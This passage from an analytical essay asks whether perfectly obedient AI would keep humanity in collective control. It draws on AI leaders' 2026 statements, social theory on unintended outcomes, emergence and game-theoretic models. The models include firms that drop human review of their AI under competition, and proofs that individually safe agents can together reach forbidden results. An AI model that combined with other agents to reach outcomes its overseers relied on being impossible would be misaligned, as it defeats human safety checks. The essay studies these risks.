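Unlike C(p, s), this definition doesn't mention anything that people control. Chin and colleagues use the analogy of a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry despite a great harvest. They focus on whether people get what they set out to get, and conclude that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Ann and Ben do this with their hand valve. On a larger scale, most people reliably get bread without directing a baker.

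The bread example also shows why this might not carry over to powerful AI. Bakers supply bread because they need customers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of dependence. Chin and colleagues argue that an entity can control others indirectly by setting constraints and incentives, but somebody has to be able to enforce the constraints and pay for the incentives. Their claim shows that direct control of AI isn't logically necessary, but not that people could manage without it.

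Another difficulty with their definition is that people who learn to want only what they can easily get will achieve more of their goals. Chin and colleagues partly deal with this by counting the replacement of productive goals with unproductive ones as a loss of control. But observers would then have to judge which goals are productive, and they may find it hard to tell manipulation from an ordinary change of mind.

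Chin and colleagues also insist that anyone discussing control should specify who has it and at what level. A family may control its own budget while its country has lost control of inflation. Public statements about AI often leave out one or both details.

### What AI leaders said in November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a dispute among AI companies. According to her sources, many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Almost everyone quoted supported human control, but they did not all describe the same thing.

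An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. This supports the reading in which every AI has a controller, though only for one company's AI, and is relevant to lines 2 and 3 of the inference. It doesn't show that people together could choose outcomes, and the spokesperson didn't claim that it did.

The technology commentator Michael Parekh came closer to making the inference. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) responds to the idea that one or two AIs might run things by describing a future with "billions of AIs working for eight billion of us". The most natural reading is that people hold all the controls between them, which would rule out a single machine ruler. But Ann and Ben held all the controls between them when their field flooded, so to show that humanity stays in control, Parekh would need a further claim about what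 eight billion people could do together.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was rejecting one way of losing control, in which people give it to machines. His sentence doesn't specify whether everyone should have control or only some people. It also doesn't rule out a world in which each AI obeys its owner but nobody has control, because markets and rivalries drive events. The word "handover" also presupposes that humanity has control to give away, which some critics deny.

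OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." This statement best fits the reading that people together can choose the outcome, since no individual could have agency over the whole future without ruling everyone else. But "people" can still mean only some people, and each person having agency over their own future would be a much weaker goal. Altman's other remarks don't settle which meaning he intended. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman told the United Nations Security Council that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". That warning is about particular decisions, and people could understand and control each one without being able to steer their combined effect.

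His colleague Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has used both individual and collective language, each time speaking for himself and not the company. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asks how to restructure a free society so as to preserve "individual rights and agency", which is distributive. But the question in the summary of *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is how people can keep control of their institutions, which they can only do together. The Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes an earlier piece in which he denied that there is any "we" who decides where AI should go, because "History does not unfold by show of hands". These positions are compatible if the relevant groups are smaller than humanity. For example, citizens might control a parliament, and members a union, even if humanity as a whole never decides anything.

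Amodei went furthest towards describing how people would settle on an outcome. Castro reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", through which people with different aims can reach a decision. He did not explain how democracies would keep that power, or how separate democracies would decide together. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. He has a point, since nearly any company could endorse these slogans under some reading. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

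Amodei replied by distinguishing AI governing society, which he called a terrible idea, from AI completing specific tasks. His examples of such tasks, listed in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Giving AI any one of these tasks does not hand over government, but it would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that giving it thousands of such tasks would not do so either, especially if they included gathering the facts officials rely on and drafting the rules they approve. Amodei seems to accept part of this point, since he said people may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and to slow some uses so that workers can adapt.

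Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In such a world, parliaments could still vote and every AI system could still do the task somebody gave it. Voters might even be jointly able to change course, but they would not know which vote would do it.

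## Evidence from social theory: outcomes that no participant chose

People have never been very good at understanding what their decisions lead to, an ability Harari fears they will lose. Social theorists have been identifying reasons for this limitation since the eighteenth century, and an honest, capable AI adviser would remove only some of them.

### Merton's five sources

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton, gives the best-known list of reasons why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody foresaw. The five reasons are ignorance, error, the "imperious immediacy of interest", basic values, and predictions that defeat themselves. Merton was writing about people who act for themselves. Obedient, well-informed AI systems would change some of these sources of unforeseen results much more than others.

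Merton pointed out that ignorance is often reasonable. Finding things out takes time and effort that people could spend on something else, so they act on what they happen to know. AI greatly reduces that time and effort, so this kind of ignorance should largely disappear. But people also need to know what others are about to do, and they can't look up a decision that nobody has made yet. AI may not help with this if the others are also waiting for their assistants to predict what everyone else will do.

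Merton's main example of error was the habit of assuming that what worked last time will work again, even when circumstances have changed. An attentive assistant would catch many such mistakes. But if copies of one model advise a million people, those people are liable to make the same mistake at the same time. Home buyers' mistakes about the market partly cancel out when each buyer misjudges it differently, but not when everyone misjudges it in the same direction. So AI would probably reduce the number of errors while making some of the remaining ones more damaging.

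Merton used the phrase "immediacy of interest" for cases where someone wants a result so much that they disregard whatever else the action will do. This differs from ignorance because the person could have known about the other effects but didn't look. The neglected effects can be good. Merton cited Adam Smith's merchant, who thinks only of his own gain and benefits society without meaning to. Economists call a cost or benefit an external effect when it falls on other people and the actor ignores it. Obedient AI seems likely to strengthen this source of unintended effects, since it tries to do what its principal intends, which is to get the immediate result. A good assistant might mention the side effects, but the principal can proceed anyway, and can now get far more done in a day.

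Merton took his example of basic values from Max Weber. Some Protestants regarded hard work and thrift as duties, so they grew rich, and their wealth then weakened the austerity that had produced it. They worked and saved because they thought it right, whatever came of it, so they hadn't miscalculated. Obedient AI would do little to change this source of unintended outcomes, because it serves the values its principal already has. An assistant that tried to change its principal's convictions because it disliked where they were leading would no longer be obedient.

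Finally, a public prediction about society can change what it predicts, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. Karl Marx forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Merton thought this forecast encouraged workers to organise, which helped prevent what Marx had predicted.

AI would make the effect more common, because it gives everyone forecasts and the means to act on them at once. Suppose 1,000 commuters choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and that when the forecast for the bridge is *x* cars, 1,000 − *x* drivers take it. A forecast of 200 brings 800 cars, and a forecast of 800 brings 200. Only a forecast of 500 comes true. A forecaster who allows for the drivers' reactions can therefore get it right, and an accurate forecast exists whenever the number of cars varies continuously with the forecast. But that doesn't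 make 500 a good number of cars for the bridge. The drivers' assistants would also all have to arrive at the same forecast, which is easier if they are copies of one model. Uniformity would therefore be useful here, even though it makes errors worse.

### When everyone knows and does it anyway

Merton's list mixes cases where people lack information with cases where information would make no difference. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster separated the two in *Logic and Society* (1978).

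Elster used the term "counterfinality" for cases in which everyone acts on an assumption about the others that could be true for any one person but can't be true for all of them. He tied this to the fallacy of composition, which he described as wrongly supposing that what is possible for any single person must be possible for everyone at once. For example, any one depositor can empty their bank account on Monday morning, but they can't all do so, because the bank has lent out most of the money. If W(i) means that depositor i gets all their money on Monday, and ◇ means "it is possible that", then ∀i ◇W(i) is true and ◇∀i W(i) is false.

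Pig farming is a standard case. Pork was expensive last year, so each farmer expects a high price again and breeds more pigs. All the pigs reach the market together, and the price collapses. An AI adviser that knew the other farmers' plans would warn its own farmer, who would then have a selfish reason to cut back. Once enough farmers cut back, the price holds up, so better advice solves this problem without any agreement among them.

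Elster's other category is suboptimality. Everyone correctly foresees what the others will do and what will result, but they still produce an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model.

One of Elster's examples, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, shows how close counterfinality and suboptimality can be. Chinese peasants each cleared trees to gain farmland. Without the trees, the soil washed away, and they ended up with less land than before. This was counterfinality because the peasants didn't foresee the result. Now suppose each peasant has an honest and obedient AI adviser. It correctly tells the peasant that the slope will fail if everyone clears, that the neighbours are going to clear, and that one family's trees can't hold the soil by themselves, so the family may as well have the extra land while it lasts. The peasants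 clear the hill as before. The advice has turned counterfinality into suboptimality, because they now foresee the erosion, but they still lose the land.

Elster later remarked that the two often look identical in overt behaviour, so telling them apart requires finding out what people believed. The difference affects the remedy, since peasants who didn't foresee the erosion need information, while those who did need a way to bind one another. The economist Thomas Schelling (1971) made a related point in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, writing that "'Freedom of choice' is sometimes nothing more than the lack of enforceable contract". He observed that people who would never donate money to the government may still vote for compulsory taxes to pay for public goods.

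This weakens Davidson's defence of the inference, which relies on truthful AI advisers to keep leaders from losing their power. Suppose two leaders both see that they will eventually lose their positions if they keep racing to automate, but that either would lose theirs sooner by stopping alone. Truthful advice would confirm their fears without giving either a reason to stop. Davidson's defence is stronger if the leaders are few enough to make a bargain and check that the others keep it. But then they would keep their power largely because of the bargain, which is the kind of connection between principals that line 4 assumes.

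### Order that nobody designed

Merton warned that unforeseen results are not necessarily undesirable, a point that an older tradition emphasizes much more. Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations stumble upon establishments (institutions such as forms of government) that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He thought that people respond to their circumstances, and that the crowd seldom changes course to follow the plan of a "single projector", meaning one person with a scheme.

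Ferguson was describing people's blindness as much as their success. *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* recounts how the economist Friedrich Hayek shortened Ferguson's words into a slogan for unplanned outcomes that benefit people. In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design*, Hayek (1967) argued that social theorists were still misled by the ancient Greeks' division of everything into the natural and the artificial, which left no room for things that people make without planning to. Language is the obvious example. No one designed English grammar, and no committee could have, though people once supposed that some genius had invented language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* adds that languages adapt well to what their speakers need, but that it makes no sense to call any language optimally efficient.

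By the definition of collective control used here, humanity doesn't control the development of English, because speakers never settle on an outcome and a different choice by any one speaker would hardly matter. Few people would call this lack of control a loss. So a defender of obedient AI might give up the claim about control and argue that people who direct their own machines will produce a good society without steering it, much as speakers produced a good language.

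That would be a different conclusion from line 5, and it needs its own support. Language suits people because its speakers are people, and words they can't understand or pronounce tend to die out. If AI systems did most of the trading, writing and administration, the forms that spread would be those that worked well for the AI systems. These forms might suit people too, since the systems would still act for human principals. But each principal would judge their own results, and no one would reject bad institutions the way listeners reject unintelligible words. Hayek's examples therefore depend on the kind of human participation that Kulveit and colleagues expect to shrink.

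### Emergence

Theorists often say that outcomes like these "emerge", meaning that the parts interact to give the whole a property that the parts lack. The main accounts of emergence don't support the idea that this process is mysterious, or that loss of control is therefore inevitable, though the word can give both impressions.

John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes combine. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, he used the phrase "composition of causes" for every case in which the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. For example, if one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have gone had the forces acted one after the other. Chemical effects don't add up in this way. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and in Mill's day nobody could predict the result of a new combination without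 trying it. He called the new laws that arise in such cases "heteropathic".

In a later chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill held that the composition of causes is the universal law in social life. He insisted that people in society are still people and, unlike elements in a chemical reaction, don't turn into another kind of substance when they come together.

Even if Mill was right about this, line 4 doesn't follow, because people can lose collective control even when the effects of their actions simply add up. One of Mill's own examples is a reservoir with a stream running in at one end and a drain emptying it at the other. Each has its full effect, and the water level stays the same. If different people had opened the stream and the drain, they would be in the same position as the owners of the heater and the cooler. The result would be a simple sum, but neither would have wanted it.

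In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, for 30 years before they explained it. Size alone can change how things behave. Under the same laws, an ammonia molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, while a sugar molecule with some 40 atoms never does. By analogy, a company could understand one assistant and its user perfectly and still be unable to work out what a hundred million such pairs would do. Anderson warned that there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex cultural ones, so the analogy is a reason for caution but doesn't prove anything about society.

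The philosopher Mark Bedau offered a more exact definition. Take a system S whose parts change according to a rule D. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed that a large-scale state P of the system is weakly emergent if and only if:

P can be derived from D and the external conditions of S, but only by simulation.

The external conditions include the starting position and anything that later enters from outside. Simulating the system means applying the rule repeatedly and seeing what happens. Even someone with unlimited intelligence would have no shortcut, though they could run the simulation faster.

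Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them are. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five living cells but throws off debris in every direction. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Provably, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise.

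Every cell in this game obeys a one-sentence rule without exception, yet an observer who checked every cell would learn nothing about step 1,103. The game is a counterexample to the idea that reliable parts make a predictable whole. It is a weaker analogy for human control, since cells have no principals and nobody is trying to steer the grid.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from Wilson and others that Bedau's definition describes the limits of what people can know rather than a feature of the world. This dispute is serious in metaphysics but hardly matters to the question of control, because people can only guide outcomes using what they can find out.

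### Schelling's segregation model

In the first version of Schelling's model of residential segregation, a line of 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order represents residents from two groups. Each resident wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to belong to their own group. At the start, 26 of the 70 are dissatisfied. They take turns moving to the nearest spot that meets their demand. Some of these moves make other residents dissatisfied, so there is a second round, after which everyone is satisfied.

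The line now consists of six solid blocks of about 12 residents each. On average, 81.5% of a resident's neighbours belong to the same group, although nobody asked for more than 50%. Thirty residents have no neighbour from the other group. An alternating line of stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, but the moves don't produce one.

Schelling then used a board of 13 by 16 squares, with 138 residents and the other squares empty. In the random starting position, about half of each resident's neighbours were of their own group. When residents demanded that at least half their neighbours be like them, five-sixths of the zeros' neighbours ended up being zeros, and four-fifths of the stars' neighbours were stars. Moving the residents in a different order separated the groups even more sharply. But when residents demanded only about a third, the separation was mild, with fewer than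 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one.

Segregation rises steeply as the share of same-group neighbors that residents demand goes from about 35% to 50%, because three effects compound. More residents are dissatisfied at the start, those who move join denser clusters of their own group, and each move leaves more previously content residents dissatisfied.

Giving every resident an obedient AI house-hunter would not change this result. In Schelling's model, residents already find homes that meet their preferences and move there without difficulty, so the AIs could only speed up the process. Lines 1 to 3 of the inference would all hold, but the city would still have a pattern that no resident chose.

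It is less clear whether segregation would be a bad result. Residents in the basic model are equally content in mixed and segregated areas, so nobody ends up with something they opposed. The model shows people getting what they don't want only if some of them would have liked a mixture. Schelling tried that as well, for instance by having residents with eight neighbours insist that at least three and at most six be from their own group. Mixed patterns did appear, but they took many more moves to reach, and more residents might never find a place that suited them.

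The model is also poor evidence about actual cities. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls it extremely beautiful and profound on the subject of outcomes nobody wants, but states that it has absolutely nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Schelling had set aside organised discrimination and income differences at the outset, and he allowed that on some grounds his own topic might rank third behind them. He showed only that mild individual preferences can produce a strong collective pattern, so an observer can't infer the preferences from the pattern.

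### Steering an outcome that nobody chose

Some emergent outcomes are predictable, which counts against concluding that emergent outcomes are out of human hands. In Schelling's model, the exact arrangement depends on who moves first, but the general character of the outcome doesn't, and someone who has run the model a few times can say roughly what will happen next time. Similarly, Bedau notes that most random patterns in the Game of Life soon produce a glider (a small shape that travels across the grid), although nobody can tell this by inspection. Anyone can measure the frequency by running many random starts, and then use it to predict.

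People can also change emergent outcomes on purpose. Schelling considered a minority of 10% or 20%, scattered at random, whose members want half their neighbours to be like themselves. Few places meet that demand, so they travel far and gather in a few very large clusters. He then limited how far anyone could move. Residents who found nothing suitable within range went to the nearest place where three of their eight neighbours were like them. Such places are more common, and clusters there grew as others arrived, until everyone had the neighbours they wanted. The limit shortened their journeys as a coordinated plan would have, without anyone having to coordinate.

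Schelling adds that foresight could have a similar effect. A resident who knew that others would soon arrive could stop at a small cluster and wait. AI advisers that predicted other people's moves well might make this routine, which supports the optimists' view. But the residents' interests coincide here, so Elster's distinction would lead us to expect good advice to help.

Emergence alone therefore doesn't refute line 4. Inflation emerges from millions of separate pricing decisions, yet central banks steer it much of the time. To steer such an outcome, someone has to notice the pattern, find a rule that changes it and have the authority to impose that rule, while remaining answerable to the people it affects. Schelling could restrict movement in his model because he set its rules from outside. City planners live in the city they plan, and the residents who would have to accept the restriction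 may prefer to stay free to move.

Obedient AI could help with the first two of these tasks, since it can monitor large amounts of data and run many simulations. But it doesn't supply the authority, and it may make the patterns less stable. The frequency of gliders stays the same because the rules of the Game of Life never change, but AI companies release new models every few months, and each release can alter how millions of agents respond to prices, to regulations and to one another. Officials might have to measure the patterns again before their first correction has taken effect.

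## Evidence from formal models: obedient agents and bad collective results

A formal model is a simplified situation in which every assumption is explicit, so anyone can check what follows from it. The inference from obedient AI to human control is valid only if people have collective control in every possible situation where AI systems are perfectly obedient. One model in which the systems obey perfectly and people lack collective control is therefore enough to refute the inference, however artificial the model is.

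### Ten firms and their reviewers

Suppose ten firms each use an obedient AI system to send bids, complaints and applications to a public office that they all rely on. An employee at each firm currently reviews every message before it goes out. A firm that drops this review gains 3, because its AI can work much faster. But its extra messages slow the office down, so every firm, including the sender, loses 1.

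If *k* of the other nine firms have dropped review, a firm gets −*k* by keeping it and 3 − (*k* + 1), or 2 − *k*, by dropping it.

| Other firms that drop review | Result for a firm that keeps review | Result for a firm that drops review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Dropping review leaves a firm 2 better off than keeping it, whatever the other firms do, which makes it a dominant strategy in game theory. But if all ten firms drop review, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, instead of the 0 each would have had if all had kept their reviewers.

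Each AI system sent only the messages its firm wanted. Any firm could bring its reviewers back, but doing so alone would lower its payoff from −7 to −9. The firms could together get 0 each, but they need a way to settle on that outcome, such as an enforceable agreement or a penalty for dropping review.

Suppose the firms upgrade to AI that is more capable and just as obedient. A firm that drops review now gains 5 instead of 3, but its AI sends so many messages that every firm loses 2 instead of 1. A firm therefore gets −2*k* by keeping review and 5 − 2(*k* + 1) = 3 − 2*k* by dropping it. The incentive to drop review rises from 2 to 3, and each firm's result when all of them drop it falls from −7 to 5 − 20 = −15.

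Better AI doesn't always have this effect. If the private gain rose to 5 but the shared cost stayed at 1, all ten firms would still drop review, but each would end up with −5 instead of −7. If the gain rose above 10, they would all be better off without reviewers. In general, with *n* firms, a private gain of *b* and a cost of *c* to every firm, the firms face a dilemma when *c* < *b* < *nc*. When they all drop review, an upgrade leaves each firm worse off if *n* times the increase in *c* is greater than the increase in *b*.

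The capacity of the shared resource also matters. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, groups of varied agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest group did. Above that capacity, the sophisticated groups hardly ever overloaded it. The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated agents, which used very small language models. The simplest agents decided by coin flips that Johnson had weighted to match the resource's capacity, which explains some of their success.

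### Firms that automate away their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a more realistic dilemma with the same structure. A firm saves an amount *s* for each task it gives to AI, but the worker it lays off then spends less on what the industry sells. Call this lost spending ℓ. If the industry has *N* identical firms, they share the loss equally, so the firm that laid off the worker bears only ℓ/*N* of it. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, which adds a cost of *k*α once the firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks. (This *k* is a constant, unrelated to the number of firms above.)

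A firm that cares about its own profit keeps automating until the saving no longer covers the costs it bears itself. Firms that wanted to maximise their combined profit would count the whole of the lost spending. As long as both answers lie between 0 and 1, this gives:

- What each firm chooses: α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*
- What would be best for all the firms: α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of competitors. In an example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. With very many competitors, firms then automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits, so owners lose as well as workers.

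Every firm in the model foresees this outcome. But each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so knowing their plans wouldn't change it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore describe the problem as a true externality, not a coordination failure that communication could resolve. They also find that more productive AI widens the gap through what they call a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each firm expects to win customers from its rivals by automating more, but since they all do it, no firm's share grows.

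In this model, a monopolist would not automate excessively, because it would bear all of the lost spending itself. This illustrates that the problem comes from the number of separate principals and that concentrating power can solve it, although one firm owning the entire industry would hardly count as humanity keeping control.

The basic model assumes that wages are fixed, that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and that firms all choose once, at the same time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of the model's assumptions and still find a gap. But the gap depends on laid-off workers losing income. If they quickly found equally well-paid work, ℓ would be zero and firms would automate the right amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that new kinds of work have largely made up for the jobs that machines took in the past.

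### Getting stuck and being driven out

In these dilemmas, a firm gains by defecting even when every other firm holds back. Other groups get bad results although each member would do its part if the rest did. Suppose reviewing costs a firm 5, but firms that review share the faults they find, so each of them gains 1 for every other firm that reviews. A firm that doesn't review gets 0. If all ten firms review, each gets 9 − 5 = 4, and none would gain by stopping. If no firm reviews, each gets 0, and a firm that started reviewing alone would get −5. Both situations are stable, so the firms may stay in the worse one just because they started there.

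Communication helps much more in this case. A firm that expects at least six others to review will want to review too, and once they have all started, none has a reason to break its promise. Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with the same goals to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but warn that conflicts between agents with different goals could get worse as AI improves.

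Competition can also lead to a bad result without changing anybody's mind. In the original example, dropping review gains a firm 3 and costs every firm 1. Suppose nine of the ten owners regard review as a duty and would never drop it. The tenth drops it and gets 2, while the others get −1. Each year the least profitable firm closes, with ties broken by lot, and a new firm opens that copies the most profitable one. Firms with reviewers earn 3 less than firms without them, so one of the dutiful owners goes out of business every year. After nine years, no firm has reviewers and each gets −7.

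Appealing to the owners' consciences wouldn't have prevented this, because the owners with consciences were the ones who had to close. Each directed an obedient AI system until they stopped being a principal. The remaining AI systems were just as obedient, but to people with different priorities.

This kind of selection can even spread behaviour that harms whoever adopts it. If dropping review gained a firm only 0.5, its owner would end up with −0.5 and would have been better off keeping the reviewers. But the other firms would each lose 1, so the owner would still be ahead of them, and in this model a firm survives by being ahead. Hammond and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents. When developers select agents by relative performance, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, which could favour traits such as aggression and spite.

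The nine-year story depends on unprofitable firms closing quickly and newcomers copying the leader. If enough customers would pay extra for reviewed work, the dutiful owners could stay in business. But their survival would then depend on what those customers wanted and could afford, not on how well the owners controlled their AI.

### How bad the result can be

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which each AI agent acts for a different principal. It distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent doesn't serve its own principal, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents work badly together. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The paper proves that even if every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and makes the best possible choices, the only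 equilibrium can be almost as bad for the principals as the worst possible result.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the danger can remain even when the principals want nearly the same thing. The traveller's dilemma, a well-known game, illustrates how. Ann's agent and Ben's agent each name a whole number from 2 to 100 without consulting each other. Ann and Ben both receive the lower of the two numbers in pounds. If the numbers differ, the person whose agent named the lower one also gets a £2 bonus, and the other pays a £2 penalty.

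Ann's and Ben's interests are very close, because their payments never differ by more than £4. If both agents name 100, each person gets £100. But Ann's agent could get her £101 by naming 99 instead. Ben's agent can work this out and name 98, to which the best reply is 97, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both agents to name 2, which leaves each person with £2. Two agents that stopped reasoning at 99 would have earned Ann and Ben £99 each. We can make the gap between the best shared result and the actual £2 as large as we like by raising the highest number the agents may name, and the two payments will still differ by at most £4. Hammond and colleagues cite this work in support of their claim that alignment is not enough.

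Sourbut and colleagues also calculate a limit on how much the principals can lose. When every agent is perfectly obedient and competent, and the agents give the principals' interests the right relative weights, the limit is proportional to

(1 − *C*) × (*W*₁ − *W*₀).

Here *W*₁ is the best average result the agents could reach, *W*₀ is the average result in the worst equilibrium, and *C* is the fraction of the gap between them that the agents close by cooperating. For the ten firms with the original numbers, *W*₁ is 0 and *W*₀ is −7. Perfect obedience doesn't reduce that loss of 7, which the firms can avoid only by raising *C*.

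Many researchers measure this kind of loss with the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. A value of 1 means that people lose nothing by choosing separately. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999, but economists had recognised the inefficiency at least since Arthur Pigou described it in 1920.

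In Pigou's example, two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes an hour only if everybody does. Suppose every driver tells an obedient self-driving car to take the faster road. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so all the cars take it, and everyone's journey lasts an hour.

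If the drivers split up, the average journey takes *x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 hours. The average is lowest when *x* is one half, at ¼ + ½ = ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3, as in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021). This split would save half the drivers 30 minutes and leave the others' journey times unchanged, but the split isn't stable, because any car on the wide road could get its passenger there sooner by switching.

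For roads like these, where travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, however complicated the network. But *Resource Augmentation* (2020) points out that it has no upper limit if there is no restriction on how travel time depends on traffic. For example, if the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, so that it flows freely until it is nearly full and then jams, the price of anarchy is about 3.5. The ratio can't be calculated for the ten firms, because their best outcome has a cost of zero and we can't divide by zero.

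### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

The ten firms fail to reach a result they all want. A group can also reach a result that none of its members could reach alone, which is a problem if somebody was relying on them being unable to. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves that checking agents one at a time can't rule this out.

The proof represents an agent by the set of things it can do, together with rules for what those abilities make possible. For example, imagine a biscuit cupboard with two locks. One agent can open the left lock (*u*₁) and another can open the right lock (*u*₂). The forbidden result, *f*, is an open cupboard, and the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. If we write reach(*A*) for everything that becomes possible with the abilities in *A*, then:

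- reach({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}
- reach({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}
- reach({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

Spera counts a set of abilities as safe if it can't reach anything forbidden. Each agent is safe by this definition, but the pair is not, so combining safe agents doesn't always produce a safe group. This can happen only if some rule needs two or more abilities at once. If every rule needed only one, anything two agents could reach together, one of them could already reach alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

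Spera acknowledges that the example is simple and that logicians and computer security experts have long known about the phenomenon. The proof is useful mainly as a warning to companies that test the components of an AI system separately and then connect them. The abilities in the proof belong to nobody and serve no goal, so it isn't about obedience. But the owners of the two agents might each conclude that the cupboard will stay shut because their own agent can't open it. If both agents are instructed to help other agents with routine requests, the cupboard could open without either agent disobeying or either owner intending it.

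*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, November 2026) gives a different proof, using agents that send messages. In a harmless version, each agent is either a caller or a ringer and has a number. A caller sends its number to the other agent and stops. A ringer rings a forbidden bell if it receives its own number, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is harmless alone, and a pair rings the bell only if it consists of a caller and a ringer with the same number.

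Suppose an inspector wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both its members are on the list. Caller 1 is safe with ringer 2, and caller 2 is safe with ringer 1, so all four must be on the list. But caller 1 and ringer 1 ring the bell when paired, so no such list can exist.

A ringer was arguably never safe, because an inspector who sent it every number would discover what it does. That inspector could ban all ringers, including those that would never meet a matching caller. But Franco and Gershenson also prove that some forbidden computations can be split into two permitted halves, much like the two locks. Even an inspector who knew how each agent would respond to every possible message would find nothing forbidden in either of them, and would have to look at what the agents do together.

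### From models to the world

The ten-firm example refutes the inference only if no authority governs the firms. If they are part of a larger society, a government could order them to keep their reviewers, and people would still have collective control. Suppose instead that the ten players are groups that together make up all of humanity, with no authority over them and no way to bind one another. Every AI system still obeys its principal, and every principal can still correct its own system. But people collectively can't bring about the outcome they all prefer, so the inference doesn't always hold.

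In the real world, governments, contracts and habits of trust may well be enough to make the conclusion true, but they are part of line 4, which obedience doesn't establish.

Examples like these can't show how often obedient AI would lead to bad results, because their inventors chose numbers that would lead to them. Sourbut and colleagues also generated small games at random, and in these the principals did better on average when their agents were more closely aligned with them. So obedience can help people as a group, though it doesn't guarantee them a good result.

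Traffic is one of the few areas where researchers have compared a model of this kind with real behaviour. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) observes that the worst cases usually require a delicate balance of traffic and road conditions. It cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for the price of anarchy in Singapore. The measure behind this estimate can only overstate the price of anarchy, so the true figure is probably lower, and well below Pigou's 4/3.

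A similar estimate for AI would require knowing who bears the harm when a firm stops reviewing its system. In the original ten-firm example, a firm that drops review causes 10 units of harm in total but bears only 1. If each firm bore more than 3 units of the harm it caused, perhaps because it lost customers or had to pay compensation, each would do better to keep its reviewers.

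## Evidence from formal models: when individual control does add up

Once the ten firms bear enough of the harm they cause, each firm's control over its own system leads to an outcome they all prefer, even with the same AI. A defender of obedient AI can therefore accept every counterexample so far and reply that real societies have courts, prices and treaties. That reply depends on extra premises, and writing them out makes it easier to judge.

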